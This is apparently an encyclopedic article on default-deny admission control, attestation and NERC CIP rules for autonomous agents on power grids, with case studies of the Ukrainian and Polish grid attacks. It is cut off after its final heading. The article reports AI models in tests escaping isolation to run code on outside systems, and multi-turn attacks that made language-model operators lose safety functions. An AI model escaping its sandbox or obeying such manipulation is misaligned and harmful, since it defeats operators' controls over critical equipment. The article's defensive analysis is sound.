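# Default-deny admission control and attested identity for autonomous agents in critical infrastructure

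## Control systems, software agents and the rule that refuses by default

Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and railways depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, valves and turbines. Most software in these systems does only what engineers fixed in advance. In 2025 and 2026, several grid companies began to add agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An agent that uses a language model to choose its actions is an AI agent. A company that connects agents to its equipment must decide which agents may connect and which of their actions may take effect, a check called admission control. Under default deny, the check refuses anything that nobody has explicitly permitted. A company can also require attestation, which is signed evidence of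 what software or hardware is running, and give an agent an identity credential only if that evidence matches known good values. This credential is called an attested identity.

Default-deny admission control and attested identity are meant to keep harmful commands from reaching equipment. Each will also occasionally block a command that the equipment needs, which on a power grid can do as much damage as an attack.

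### From the sensor to the operator

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, breaks a control system into a few parts. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the current in a line. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command, which an actuator carries out. On a grid, the most important actuator is the circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt the full current of a line. Breakers and sensors sit together in substations, the fenced yards where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. In each substation, a small computer called the remote terminal unit gathers the readings and passes commands to the equipment.

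A server in the control centre polls field devices in the substations at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and displays the state of the network. Operators watch the display, adjust settings and send commands to the devices over the same path.

A protective relay trips a breaker when it measures a fault, and its local programming usually lets it do this without instructions from the control centre. A check at the centre therefore does not affect the relay's own trips, and the relay can still clear a short circuit if the check wrongly refuses a request. But the relay protects only its own piece of equipment and cannot rebalance supply and demand across a region.

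### What agents do on grids in 2026

In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 industry panel, Khuhro reports how Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) divided operators' work into three stages: making sense of alarms and forecasts, deciding between options, and acting by dispatching generators or switching lines. Agents are common in the first stage and become scarce towards the last.

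For diagnosis, EPRI (2026) offers aLLarMa, a language-model tool that sorts control-room alarms by urgency and answers plain-English questions about them. Dispatchers in Jiaxing, China, use a "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang, which flags anomalies and generates work tickets. One dispatcher told China Daily (2025) that the company's trial cut the time spent looking up information by 30 percent. Tools that give switching advice are mostly at the research stage. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to propose which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to prevent wildfires. The model learns by imitating a conventional optimizer and writes its plans in a fixed grammar so that other software can parse and verify them.

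Little of this appears to have reached real control rooms. In February 2026 *Grid-Mind* (2026) described language-model agents for power operations as still at an early stage, and in July *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) called deployment at real transmission operators challenging. There are exceptions, and two of them show how widely they vary.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's high-voltage grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of plants and lines send it more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. CAISO and the software vendor OATI built a set of AI agents called Genie to review these requests. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that during the pilot, one agent picked out keywords, others searched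 past outages for similar cases, and others wrote nightly summaries, while CAISO's staff tested each agent separately. Khuhro, whose company sells Genie, says it is now in production and reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes a night. Genie does not control equipment, and in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's description of the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised that the AI's suggestions would stay advisory and that operators would keep the final decision.

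In Xinchang County, also in eastern China, an agent does command equipment. On 12 June 2026, solar output there surged until power flowed backwards through the local network. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that a dispatch agent of the company State Grid Zhejiang ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing the operating mode of five lines. The agent learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Xinhua mentions no language model, so the case is evidence about agents in general but provides little evidence about AI agents. Xinhua also doesn't describe what checks, if any, the agent's orders had to pass before they reached the hydropower units.

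An adviser like Genie can still do harm because people act on its advice. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) warns that a fluent dispatch report can describe a schedule that breaks the grid's physical limits without mentioning the violation. A person still decides whether to act on that report, whereas in a system like Xinchang's, the admission check may be the last safeguard before a command reaches the breaker.

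### Permission rather than exclusion

An admission check can refuse requests known to be bad and allow the rest, as an email program does with blocked senders. Under default deny, the operator instead lists the requests known to be good, and the check refuses all others. If both lists were complete, the two rules would give the same answers, but default deny also refuses requests that nobody anticipated, which the first rule would allow.

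Refusing access by default is an older idea than most of the equipment on the grid. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, includes "fail-safe defaults" among its eight design principles for computer security: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They assumed that designers make mistakes. If a mechanism grants permission explicitly, a mistake tends to refuse somebody who should have access, which they called "a safe situation" because that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people explicitly tends to let somebody in, and may never be noticed in normal use.

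Two more of their principles matter for agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Shortcuts such as remembering an earlier approval are therefore suspect, because the permission may have changed since. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage if the program goes wrong.

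Agents strengthen the case for default deny but make the rule harder to apply. A conventional control program sends a fixed set of commands that an engineer can list in full. An agent composes its own sequences of commands, so nobody can list all the harmful ones in advance. Listing the safe ones is also difficult, because a breaker that is safe to open on its own may be disastrous to open after another one.

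### Four questions about one breaker

Suppose an agent in a control centre asks to open a breaker at a substation, because the line behind it is overloaded. The check has four questions to settle:

1. Who is asking?
2. What software is it?
3. What may it do?
4. Is this action acceptable now?

The request reaches a gateway in front of the control server. It names the breaker and the action, and includes a credential, typically a digital certificate that matches a secret key. The gateway authenticates the agent by checking whether the requester holds the key tied to the identity it claims. This check cannot fully establish who is asking, because a thief with a copied key would also pass.

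Authentication alone doesn't show which software is using a key. The genuine agent, a tampered copy of it and an intruder's script all look the same if they hold the same key. Attestation addresses this by measuring the software before the agent gets its credential.

The next step is authorization, which decides what an authenticated requester may do. The gateway checks the request against a policy, a set of rules such as "this agent may open breakers 1 to 6 at this substation". If a rule allows the request, the check continues. Otherwise default deny applies, and the gateway refuses the request even if no rule forbids it.

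Engineers may have written that policy months ago, and the grid changes by the minute. Opening breaker 4 could relieve an overload at noon but black out a town at six, when the parallel line is out for repair. A well-designed gateway therefore also tests the action against the present state of the grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) surveys research designs that do this, including Grid-Agent, which tries actions in a sandbox, and TwinGridShield, which runs them through a simplified model of the grid's power flows. The paper also reports that none of the earlier work it surveys tests what happens when the evidence used by both the agent and its gate is corrupted. If an intruder feeds the same false reading to both, the agent proposes the wrong action and the gate approves it.

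If the request passes, the command goes through the control server and the remote terminal unit to the breaker. If it fails, the agent gets a refusal and the breaker stays as it was. Either way, the gateway logs the identity, the request, the decision and the time. NIST describes a similar process for an office door with a badge reader. The reader sends the badge data to a controller, a server approves or denies the request, the door unlocks or stays locked, and the system logs every attempt.

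A log of decisions may not be enough for AI agents. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believed that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. The gateway's log records that the agent asked to open breaker 4 and that a rule allowed it. The agent's reason for asking depends on what it read beforehand, which somebody has to record separately.

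With a language model, knowing which software is running is also a weaker guide to what it will do, because its behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as on its code. In NRT-Bench, a benchmark that *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites, attackers used several turns of interaction to make teams of language-model operators in a simulated nuclear control room lose critical safety functions. An attack through conversation leaves the software unchanged, so the agent would pass attestation and hold a valid key. Only the policy and the test against current conditions could stop the command.

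### Two ways to be wrong

The gateway can make two kinds of error. It can accept a harmful or unauthorized request (a false admission), in which case the breaker opens and the town loses power. It can also refuse a legitimate request (a false denial), which leaves the breaker closed and the line behind it overheating until a relay trips it or someone intervenes. Default deny reduces false admissions but increases false denials.

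Refusing by default usually works well for files on a shared computer. A user who cannot open a file complains, an administrator corrects the list, and the file is still there. But Saltzer and Schroeder's argument depends on somebody noticing a mistaken refusal quickly, and it works best where little happens in the meantime. Neither condition is certain on a grid. If an agent reads alarms every minute, a mistake in that permission shows up at once. But the agent may not need to open a certain breaker for years, so the first sign of a missing rule may be a refusal during an emergency.

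Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that refusing access can itself do harm, and counted "unauthorized denial of use" among the three kinds of security violation. They had intruders in mind, but an overly strict access control can also shut out legitimate users when there is no intruder.

Blocked or delayed information is a more serious harm in operational technology (OT) than in office computing. According to NIST, safety comes first in OT, and integrity and availability typically rank above confidentiality. NIST's list of possible incidents includes unauthorized commands, but the first item is blocked or delayed information that leaves operators unable to see or control their equipment. The guide also describes how such a loss could spread without anyone sending a harmful command. A microwave link fails, and the control centre loses contact with part of the grid. A large generating unit goes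 offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance sets off a cascade that ends in a wide blackout.

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. A 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators. Enlit World reported that while the voltage was rising, the grid had substantial unused capacity in shunt reactors, which are coils that pull voltage down. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand, which took time. The reactors alone do not explain the blackout, and the published causes do not include an admission check that refused a request. Still, a gateway that refused an agent's request to switch in a reactor would also leave it off while the voltage rose.

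A similar difficulty arises when the check breaks down, for instance because the gateway loses contact with the server that holds the policy. The gateway can fail closed and refuse everything, or fail open and allow everything. Failing closed is the obvious choice for an office file store, but for the breaker the choice depends on what else can act in time. A relay may trip the line locally, or a crew may operate the equipment by hand. Operators can also prepare emergency access (break-glass), a logged way to bypass the normal checks when delay would be dangerous. A false denial is a nuisance if one of these works within seconds. Otherwise it can be as harmful as an intrusion, and the operator has to weigh how often each error will occur and how much damage it will do.

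## The North American grid's deny-by-default rule

Regulation requires owners of large power lines, plants and control centres in North America to deny access by default at the edge of their networks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States by approving them. More than a dozen of these standards cover security and are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The default-deny rule is in CIP-005, and a utility that breaks it can be fined more than a million dollars a day. NERC wrote the rule for ordinary software, so utilities' experience with it is mostly evidence about such software.

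The CIP standards apply to the Bulk Electric System, which is roughly the lines that run at 100 kilovolts or more and the larger plants connected to them. Under CIP-002, each utility sorts the computers that control this equipment into high, medium and low impact, according to how much harm their failure or misuse could do. CIP-005 applies to the high and medium groups, while low-impact systems come under a lighter rule in CIP-003. FERC approved a stronger version of the CIP-003 rule in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

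### CIP-005 step by step

Also in March 2026, FERC approved a set of CIP standards rewritten for utilities that run many virtual computers on shared hardware. The set includes a new version of the default-deny rule, CIP-005-8. According to *Securing Tomorrow's Grid*, an account of the 2025 proposal, the new versions take effect 24 months after final approval. The older CIP-005-7 should therefore stay in force until at least spring 2028.

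Under CIP-005-7, a utility must first define an electronic security perimeter, a network border around its control computers. Every high- or medium-impact device that uses a routable protocol (the kind of addressing the internet uses) must sit inside one. Traffic from outside must enter through identified access points, usually firewalls. A device on an old serial line has no such address, so it is exempt from this requirement.

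At each access point, the utility lists the traffic it permits in each direction, records the reason for each permission, and must "deny all other access by default". One entry might let the control server connect to one substation's remote terminal unit on port 20000, the port for DNP3, a protocol that many North American utilities use to poll and command field devices. The recorded reason might be "polling and control". If a laptop that isn't on the list tries the same port, the firewall drops its traffic.

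The written reason helps keep the list of allowed traffic short. Without one, technicians may open a port for a test and forget it, and two years later nobody dares close it because nobody knows what depends on it. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs*, a summary of lessons from FERC's audits, still points to the need for regular reviews of firewall rules. In the penalty table of NERC's *CIP-005-8*, a missing reason is a less severe violation than a failure to deny unneeded traffic.

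Utilities must also have a way to detect malicious traffic that crosses the perimeter of a high-impact system or a medium-impact control centre. Anyone who logs in from outside must go through an intermediate system, a separate computer that prevents their own machine from connecting directly to the control network. The utility must encrypt the session as far as that computer and require at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a token. It must also be able to see when a vendor is connected and end the connection.

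CIP-005-8 keeps these duties but defines the border less strictly. A utility can show compliance through the settings of the software that runs its virtual machines as well as through a firewall. In its rationale, NERC (2024) acknowledges that virtualization makes "Zero Trust" designs possible, which check each request wherever it comes from instead of relying on a network perimeter. This is closer to the gateway an agent would need. The new version also exempts time-sensitive messages between protection systems from the denial rule, because that equipment cannot wait for a check.

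### What a permitted connection can carry

A basic firewall filters traffic by address, port and direction. The control server uses port 20000 both to poll the remote terminal unit for readings and to send it commands to open breakers, so the rule that permits polling also permits the commands. The firewall cannot distinguish a command to open breaker 4 that would relieve an overload from one that would black out a town.

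Some industrial firewalls can read DNP3 messages and block particular commands, but CIP-005 doesn't require one. Utilities must also detect malicious traffic, but a correctly formed command from the right server doesn't look malicious. Intruders have exploited this on real grids by sending harmful commands over connections that the utility allowed.

Software agents can also use an approved channel for a purpose nobody had in mind when approving it. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around their isolation and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keirsten Brager, in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), notes that the models had used an internal package manager, a tool for fetching software, to communicate with one another. A utility's firewall list could easily allow such a tool and give a sensible reason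 for it. OpenAI's test network was not a utility's and CIP-005 did not apply to it, so the incident is evidence about AI agents but not about how often the grid's rule fails.

If a utility installs the agent inside the perimeter, on the same network as the control server, the agent's requests never cross an access point, so CIP-005 imposes no check on them. A newer standard, CIP-015-1, partly addresses this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the perimeter is a first layer of defence at the outer boundary and that CIP-015-1 adds monitoring of the traffic inside it. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that FERC approved an updated version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Monitoring can reveal an odd command, but usually only after the control server has sent it.

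The remote-access rules also fit agents poorly. NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access by a person and excludes system-to-system communication. An agent that connects on its own from outside would therefore seem to avoid the requirements for an intermediate system and a second proof of identity, although the utility would still need to list a permission for the connection. When an agent works inside an engineer's session, the engineer's password and token show that a person started the session, but not which later commands that person chose.

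### Relief in emergencies

A rule this strict needs some provision for the day when following it would do harm. The CIP standards supply one through a defined term, the "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". NERC's glossary lists the conditions that qualify if they affect safety or the reliability of the grid:

- a risk of injury or death
- a natural disaster
- civil unrest
- an actual or imminent failure of hardware, software or equipment
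- a cyber incident that requires emergency assistance
- a response by emergency services
- the use of a mutual assistance agreement between utilities
- a large-scale shortage of staff

The term applies only to requirements that mention it, and most of those concern people and records. After a hurricane, a utility may borrow technicians from a neighbour. CIP-004 normally requires training and authorization before they get access to control systems, but an exceptional circumstance lifts both conditions. It also lifts the CIP-006 duty to escort visitors and relaxes the CIP-007 rule on how long the utility must keep its logs. Under CIP-010, it lets the utility put a new device into service without the usual vulnerability assessment.

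CIP-005 has no such exception, so its denial rule applies even during a hurricane. Declaring an exceptional circumstance does not open a port or create an emergency account. The utility still decides which connections it needs, so if the firewall is blocking a control task, staff can permit the connection at once and record the reason. But while the line behind the breaker heats up, somebody has to recognize that the firewall is the cause, reach a person who can change it, and get the change right.

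The international standard IEC 62443-3-3 (2013), which sets security requirements for industrial control systems in many sectors, also requires denial by default. Above the lowest of its four security levels, a system must be able to refuse all network traffic except what the owner has allowed. But access controls must not prevent an essential function from working, in an emergency or at any other time. Essential functions are those needed to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep the equipment available, including the operator's ability to see and control it.

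The standard therefore prohibits locking out an account that an essential function uses, even briefly. Checks on identity and permission must not stop a safety system from acting. In a plant that needs high availability, essential functions must continue if the authority that issues digital certificates fails. Attested identity can conflict with this last requirement. If an agent's credential expires every hour and the issuing server is down, the agent loses its access at the next renewal, and any essential function that relies on it stops.

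At its higher security levels, the standard also requires boundaries that can fail closed, isolating a zone when its boundary protection fails. It reconciles this with the rule on essential functions by requiring those functions to continue inside the isolated zone. Under both rules, an agent in the control centre can still send commands to a substation, provided that the substation's essential functions can continue without it. A relay that trips by itself meets that condition, but a reactor that only the agent can switch in does not.

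CIP-005 and IEC 62443-3-3 are only partly comparable. CIP-005 legally requires a utility to configure its network in a certain way. IEC 62443-3-3 mostly describes what a control system must be able to do, and it binds a utility only where a contract or national rule adopts it. Still, the IEC's wording is the better guide for designing an agent's gateway, because it requires the designer to identify in advance which refusals would be dangerous.

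### When the model changes and the software doesn't

Permission rests on the assumption that the software now running is the software someone approved, and CIP-010 is meant to keep that true. For each high- or medium-impact system, a utility records a baseline of the operating system or firmware, the commercial and open-source programs installed, any custom software, the open network ports, and the security patches. Staff must authorize and document each change from the baseline. Before each change, they identify which security controls it could affect, and afterwards they check that those controls still work. On high-impact systems, they must also look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

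A vendor's model update can leave every element of the CIP-010 baseline unchanged, a gap Brager describes in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026). Suppose a utility approves version 3.1 of an agent that sends grid readings to a language model on the vendor's servers and receives a proposed action in return. The vendor then replaces the model but keeps the product name. The utility's copy of the program is still version 3.1, with the same ports and patches, so the next 35-day check finds no change. Yet the agent may now propose opening a breaker in a situation where it did not during testing.

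Parts of an agent other than the model can also change unnoticed. Brager lists seven kinds of change that should reopen an approval, including new permissions, new data connections, and changes to the points where a human must approve an action. The last may be the easiest to overlook. If somebody switches off a confirmation step, an agent that used to advise operators begins to act by itself, even though no new software was installed. For a change of model, Brager recommends recording the model's identifier and version date, the tests the utility ran, and the utility's decision on whether to go back to the old model.

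A utility could avoid silent updates by running the model on its own computers and adding the model file's digital fingerprint to the baseline. This would not cover the text and data that the model reads, which also shape its behaviour. Staff would also need to test every new version before use, and the agent would run on an ageing model in the meantime. A utility that depends on a hosted model and refuses unreviewed versions could lose the agent when the vendor withdraws the approved one. Losing an agent that sorts alarms would be an inconvenience, but losing one that balances voltage would amount to wrongly denying all its requests at once.

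The standards that FERC approved in March 2026 change this part of the regime. *Securing Tomorrow's Grid* describes a move from rigid baseline updates to processes centred on authorization. That should suit virtual machines, which a utility may create and delete many times a day. It probably won't solve the problem of hosted models, because an authorization process still starts with a request for a change, and nobody at the utility requests the changes to a hosted model.

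State regulators have begun with the more basic task of finding out which AI tools utilities use. New York ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI by 16 November 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports the regulators' view that the growing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. Utilities need to know which tools they have before they can review changes to them, though an inventory will quickly go out of date if vendors keep changing the models.

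### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

On 13 October 2026, FERC released its staff's report on the year's CIP audits, *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*. Patrick Miller summarizes it in Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. As in other years, most of what the auditors examined met the requirements, but they also found some possible violations and security risks. One of the report's three lessons concerns what FERC calls "super intelligence" tools. According to Brager, FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

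The auditors found such tools increasingly embedded in networks that fall under the CIP standards. Utilities generally had the tools under control but varied in how they handled the tools' access. FERC's staff linked this to three requirements of CIP-004-7, which cover granting access to control systems, revoking it, and protecting sensitive information about those systems, such as network diagrams. The lesson concerns what the tools can access, and neither Miller's summary nor Brager's article mentions an AI agent operating grid equipment.

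CIP-004's access rules are designed around employees. A manager authorizes access because the job needs it, staff review the privileges at least every 15 months, and the utility removes remote access within 24 hours of dismissing someone. An AI assistant is never hired or dismissed. It may also work through an engineer's account, which lets it reach whatever the engineer can. AI models go through several generations in 15 months. Brager points out that access approval assumes a tool stays much the same until the next review, which AI tools seldom do.

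Another lesson applies to agents, though FERC did not connect it with AI. In two arrangements, a parent company or a shared contractor controlled generation for several plant operators from one control centre. Together the plants met the criteria for medium impact, but each operator had rated its own systems as low impact. Because CIP-005 does not cover low-impact systems, this kind of mistake exempts a control centre from the full default-deny rule that should apply to it. An agent installed there could command several companies' generators with only the weaker protection meant for a single small plant.

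The report makes only voluntary recommendations. Audits like these measure compliance, so they cannot show how many intrusions the perimeter has stopped or how many legitimate commands it has blocked.

### Whether the standards can admit generative AI

The blogger Tom Alrich thinks no amount of change control would be enough. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (2026), he argues that people accept a risky technology when they can assess the risk beforehand and trust the supplier to fix serious faults. He thinks large language models fail both tests. Nobody can understand a model's internal structure well enough to be sure it won't switch off a line in response to a nonexistent emergency, and a supplier that suppresses one bad behaviour can't be sure it won't return in another form. He concludes that AI agents should never control or monitor the grid, and that NERC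 should never rewrite CIP-004 to treat them like employees who have passed a background check.

He was answering people who had suggested something close to that. Alrich describes a discussion among well-known figures in grid security about how, rather than whether, to extend the CIP standards to AI. Brager takes a more moderate position, arguing that a utility's existing staff and controls can govern agents, with change management as the model. Her own examples show that this would take a lot of work, because many important changes never go through the change process.

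Alrich asks for too much when he says that the grid needs "100% certainty". Utilities cannot be certain that a human operator will never open the wrong breaker, even after training and a background check. His objection would also apply to agents that use no language model. The dispatch agent in Xinchang was trained by trial and reward, which usually produces a system that is just as hard to inspect as a language model.

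His point about repair is harder to answer. When a conventional program opens the wrong breaker, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and test the correction. When a language model makes a similar mistake, the vendor can retrain it, but the utility can only run a sample of new tests to check that the fault is gone. That is a strong reason to limit what the agent can do, but a weaker reason to exclude it altogether, because a gateway can refuse a dangerous command without anyone understanding why the model proposed it. CIP-005 doesn't require such a gateway, and a utility that relied on the perimeter alone would be exposed to the failure Alrich describes.

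Alrich does allow AI to advise. NERC applies the CIP standards to a device if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and he reasons that a model that only advises an authorized person has no such effect. He adds that this is safe unless the person is naive enough to follow the advice blindly. But a careful dispatcher who has to confirm hundreds of recommendations in one night may also approve a bad one. The command would then come from an authorized employee over a permitted connection, and no requirement in CIP-005 would stop it.

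Alrich observes that NERC wrote almost all of its standards before generative AI mattered, and that they neither permit nor forbid it. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) set out to evaluate whether the existing standards give enough protection against emerging risks. Until NERC changes the standards, a utility that wants to check an agent's individual commands has to design that check itself.

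## Grid attacks with stolen access, and AI agents in a test plant

Intruders attacked power companies in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and in Poland in December 2025. They did much of the damage with real passwords, the companies' own control programs, or commands that the equipment was built to obey. These attacks show what an admission check has to withstand, but they are not evidence about AI agents, because people planned them and carried them out with ordinary software. The evidence about AI agents comes from laboratory tests and from a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

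### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at dozens of substations belonging to three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* gives a figure of 250,000 people.

The intruders had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected staff passwords. They used the passwords to log in through the companies' remote-access service, which did not require two-factor authentication, and reached the screens operators use to control the grid. At one company, an operator watched the intruders move his cursor and open breakers, and he could not regain control.

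The outages lasted one to six hours. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Remote control took far longer to recover because the intruders had also ruined the devices linking the substations to the control centres. The companies ran parts of their networks by hand for months.

In the next attack, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation of the national grid company Ukrenergo, north of Kyiv, lost power. The city lost about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of its demand at that hour. Staff switched to manual operation and restored the supply in a little over an hour. It is still not publicly clear how the intruders first got into Ukrenergo's network. Once inside, they installed a program on computers that could communicate with the substation's equipment. The program, which the security company ESET later named Industroyer, sent valid commands to open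 the breakers without needing anyone at a control screen.

Industroyer also contained a component meant to disable protective relays, but it did not work. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the intruders were counting on the crews to restore power by hand, re-energizing lines whose relays no longer worked. The next fault could then have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace.

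### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, traces the attack to the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each substation had a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway, with a login that was open to the internet and required only a password. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access to several farms. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords.

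The intruders disabled the remote terminal units, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms. But the farms kept generating and no customer lost power. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. CERT Polska does not say when the remote links were restored. Such substations are usually unstaffed, which probably slowed the repairs.

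The same intruders tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They had logged in through accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. Somebody had been exploring the plant's network since the spring, with a particular interest in its control systems. The plant's antivirus software did not recognize the wiping program. Another security tool, which watched for programs that alter decoy files, stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines.

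A smaller heat-and-power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, fared worse. At about 7 a.m. a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, and the plant's combined production of heat and electricity stopped. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that the intruders had reached the plant through one of the wind farms. A distribution company communicated with equipment at many sites over a private cellular network, whose settings let any device contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's own control network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this kind of route.

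The plant's staff first blamed a contractor doing maintenance there. They began recovery at about 7:30 by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. The intruders were still in the network then and stayed until about 10:10. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity. But the resets erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

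### What each check would have changed

Four kinds of check might have changed the outcome. A connection rule limits which machines may communicate, a software allowlist limits which programs may run, an attested identity ties a credential to known software, and a per-command check tests each action before it takes effect. The entries below are judgements about what would probably have happened with these checks in place, not findings by the investigators.

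| Attack | Connection rule | Software allowlist | Attested identity | Per-command check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015 | Little effect, because staff used the same route | Little effect on the blackout | Stops an outside computer but not a hijacked workstation | Could refuse the mass opening of breakers |
| Ukraine 2016 | Little effect if the infected computer had a permitted route | Probably stops the malware | Works only if the equipment demands a credential | Works if it sits close to the equipment |
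| Polish wind and solar farms | Helps until intruders control the firewall | Stops altered software but not resets | Defeats default and reused passwords | Works only if it covers maintenance functions |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Probably closes the route | Little effect | Stops the default-password login | Could refuse a remote stop, at some risk |

The smaller heat plant is the best argument for a deny-by-default connection rule. The distribution company's server had a reason to contact the plant's controller, but a router at a wind farm did not. If the private network had permitted only the server's connections, the intruders would have needed another way in. The plant's firewall might not have provided one, because they tried and failed to log in to it from inside the plant's network. CERT Polska now recommends allowlist rules between such a network and a plant's control equipment.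 It also found that the open setting was common in Poland and believes it is common abroad.

The distribution companies had considered this danger only for their own networks. They required the farms to communicate over a serial link, which makes it hard for an intruder at a farm to reach the companies' systems. But they set no requirement for the administrative page of the cellular router at the farm's end of the link, and the intruders reached the private network through that router.

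A connection rule gives much less protection when intruders take the same route as the staff. At the large heat plant, they logged in to an intermediate computer, as employees did, and moved from there to other machines. CIP-005 also calls for an intermediate computer, but with a second proof of identity, which the Polish plant and the Ukrainian companies did not require. A second proof would probably have stopped many of these logins. The rule would not have applied to most of the wind and solar farms, because sites of that size would normally count as low impact.

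Intruders who control the list can also change what it permits. At the farms, they had administrative control of the firewall and could have rewritten its rules. At the large heat plant, they added a rule that permitted all traffic to one device and turned off logging for it, and they gave the rule a name that resembled an existing entry. A reviewer who asked for the reason behind every permission might have found the rule, but an automatic check that compared traffic with the list would have found nothing wrong.

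A software allowlist would have helped most in Kyiv in 2016. Industroyer was a new program on a control-system computer, and a computer limited to approved programs would not have run it unless the intruders had enough privileges to change the list. In 2015 the intruders opened the breakers with the companies' own software, so an allowlist might at most have blocked the malware that stole the passwords and later erased computers.

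Many of the remote terminal units at Poland's wind farms could run a version of the manufacturer's software with a feature close to an allowlist, which accepts an update only if it has a valid digital signature. CERT Polska found that none of the sites with this feature had turned it on. The feature also had a flaw that let an intruder bypass it, which the manufacturer fixed in a later version. The altered software reported a version number that none of the farms used, so a simple comparison with a recorded baseline would have shown that something was wrong, though only after the damage.

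Attested identity would have stopped the intruders in Poland from relying on default passwords, which helped them more than any sophisticated technique. If the controllers had required a credential issued only to known software, the factory password would not have been enough. But much of this equipment is old and cannot check such a credential, so the owner would need to put a gateway in front of it. Kyiv would have presented a similar difficulty, because the common grid protocols, in their basic form, carry no proof of who sent a command. A substation that does not check credentials will execute commands from malware just as it does those from the control server.

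Attestation also fails when an intruder takes over a genuine machine. The workstation in Ukraine whose cursor moved by itself would have passed, because it was the right computer running the right program. Attestation may also miss a malicious program that starts after the measurement, depending on what the system measures and how often.

A gateway that checked the commands themselves against the state of the grid could have refused most of those sent in 2015, when the intruders opened breakers at dozens of substations within a short time with no fault or overload to justify it. The gateway would have needed to check commands from the operators' own screens as well as requests from any agent. In 2016 it would have had to sit at or near the substation, because the malware bypassed the usual control program.

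Such a rule is hard to write because grid operators sometimes disconnect many customers within minutes on purpose, to keep a power shortage from becoming a wider blackout. A gateway that only limited the number of breakers opened in five minutes would block these disconnections when they were needed. The gateway would also have to read the grid's frequency, which falls when supply runs short, and allow mass disconnection only when the frequency is low. An intruder who wanted to black out a city would then have a reason to falsify the frequency reading.

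The smaller heat plant presents the same problem with a single command. Its staff reported that the intruders had stopped the controllers and locked them with a password. A gateway could refuse any remote request to stop a controller while the turbine is running, but operators may need to stop a turbine quickly when a bearing overheats, and a false denial could then destroy the machine. A sensible rule might always allow the stop but refuse the password change, because the password kept the staff from restarting the controllers normally.

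At the wind farms, the intruders loaded bad software, deleted files and reset devices, but sent no harmful grid commands. Those actions are all maintenance functions, so a check that examined only breaker commands would have missed the attack. Maintenance is easier to restrict than breaker operations, because a farm can usually delay a software update by a day, but not a disconnection from a faulty line.

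### Recovery by hand

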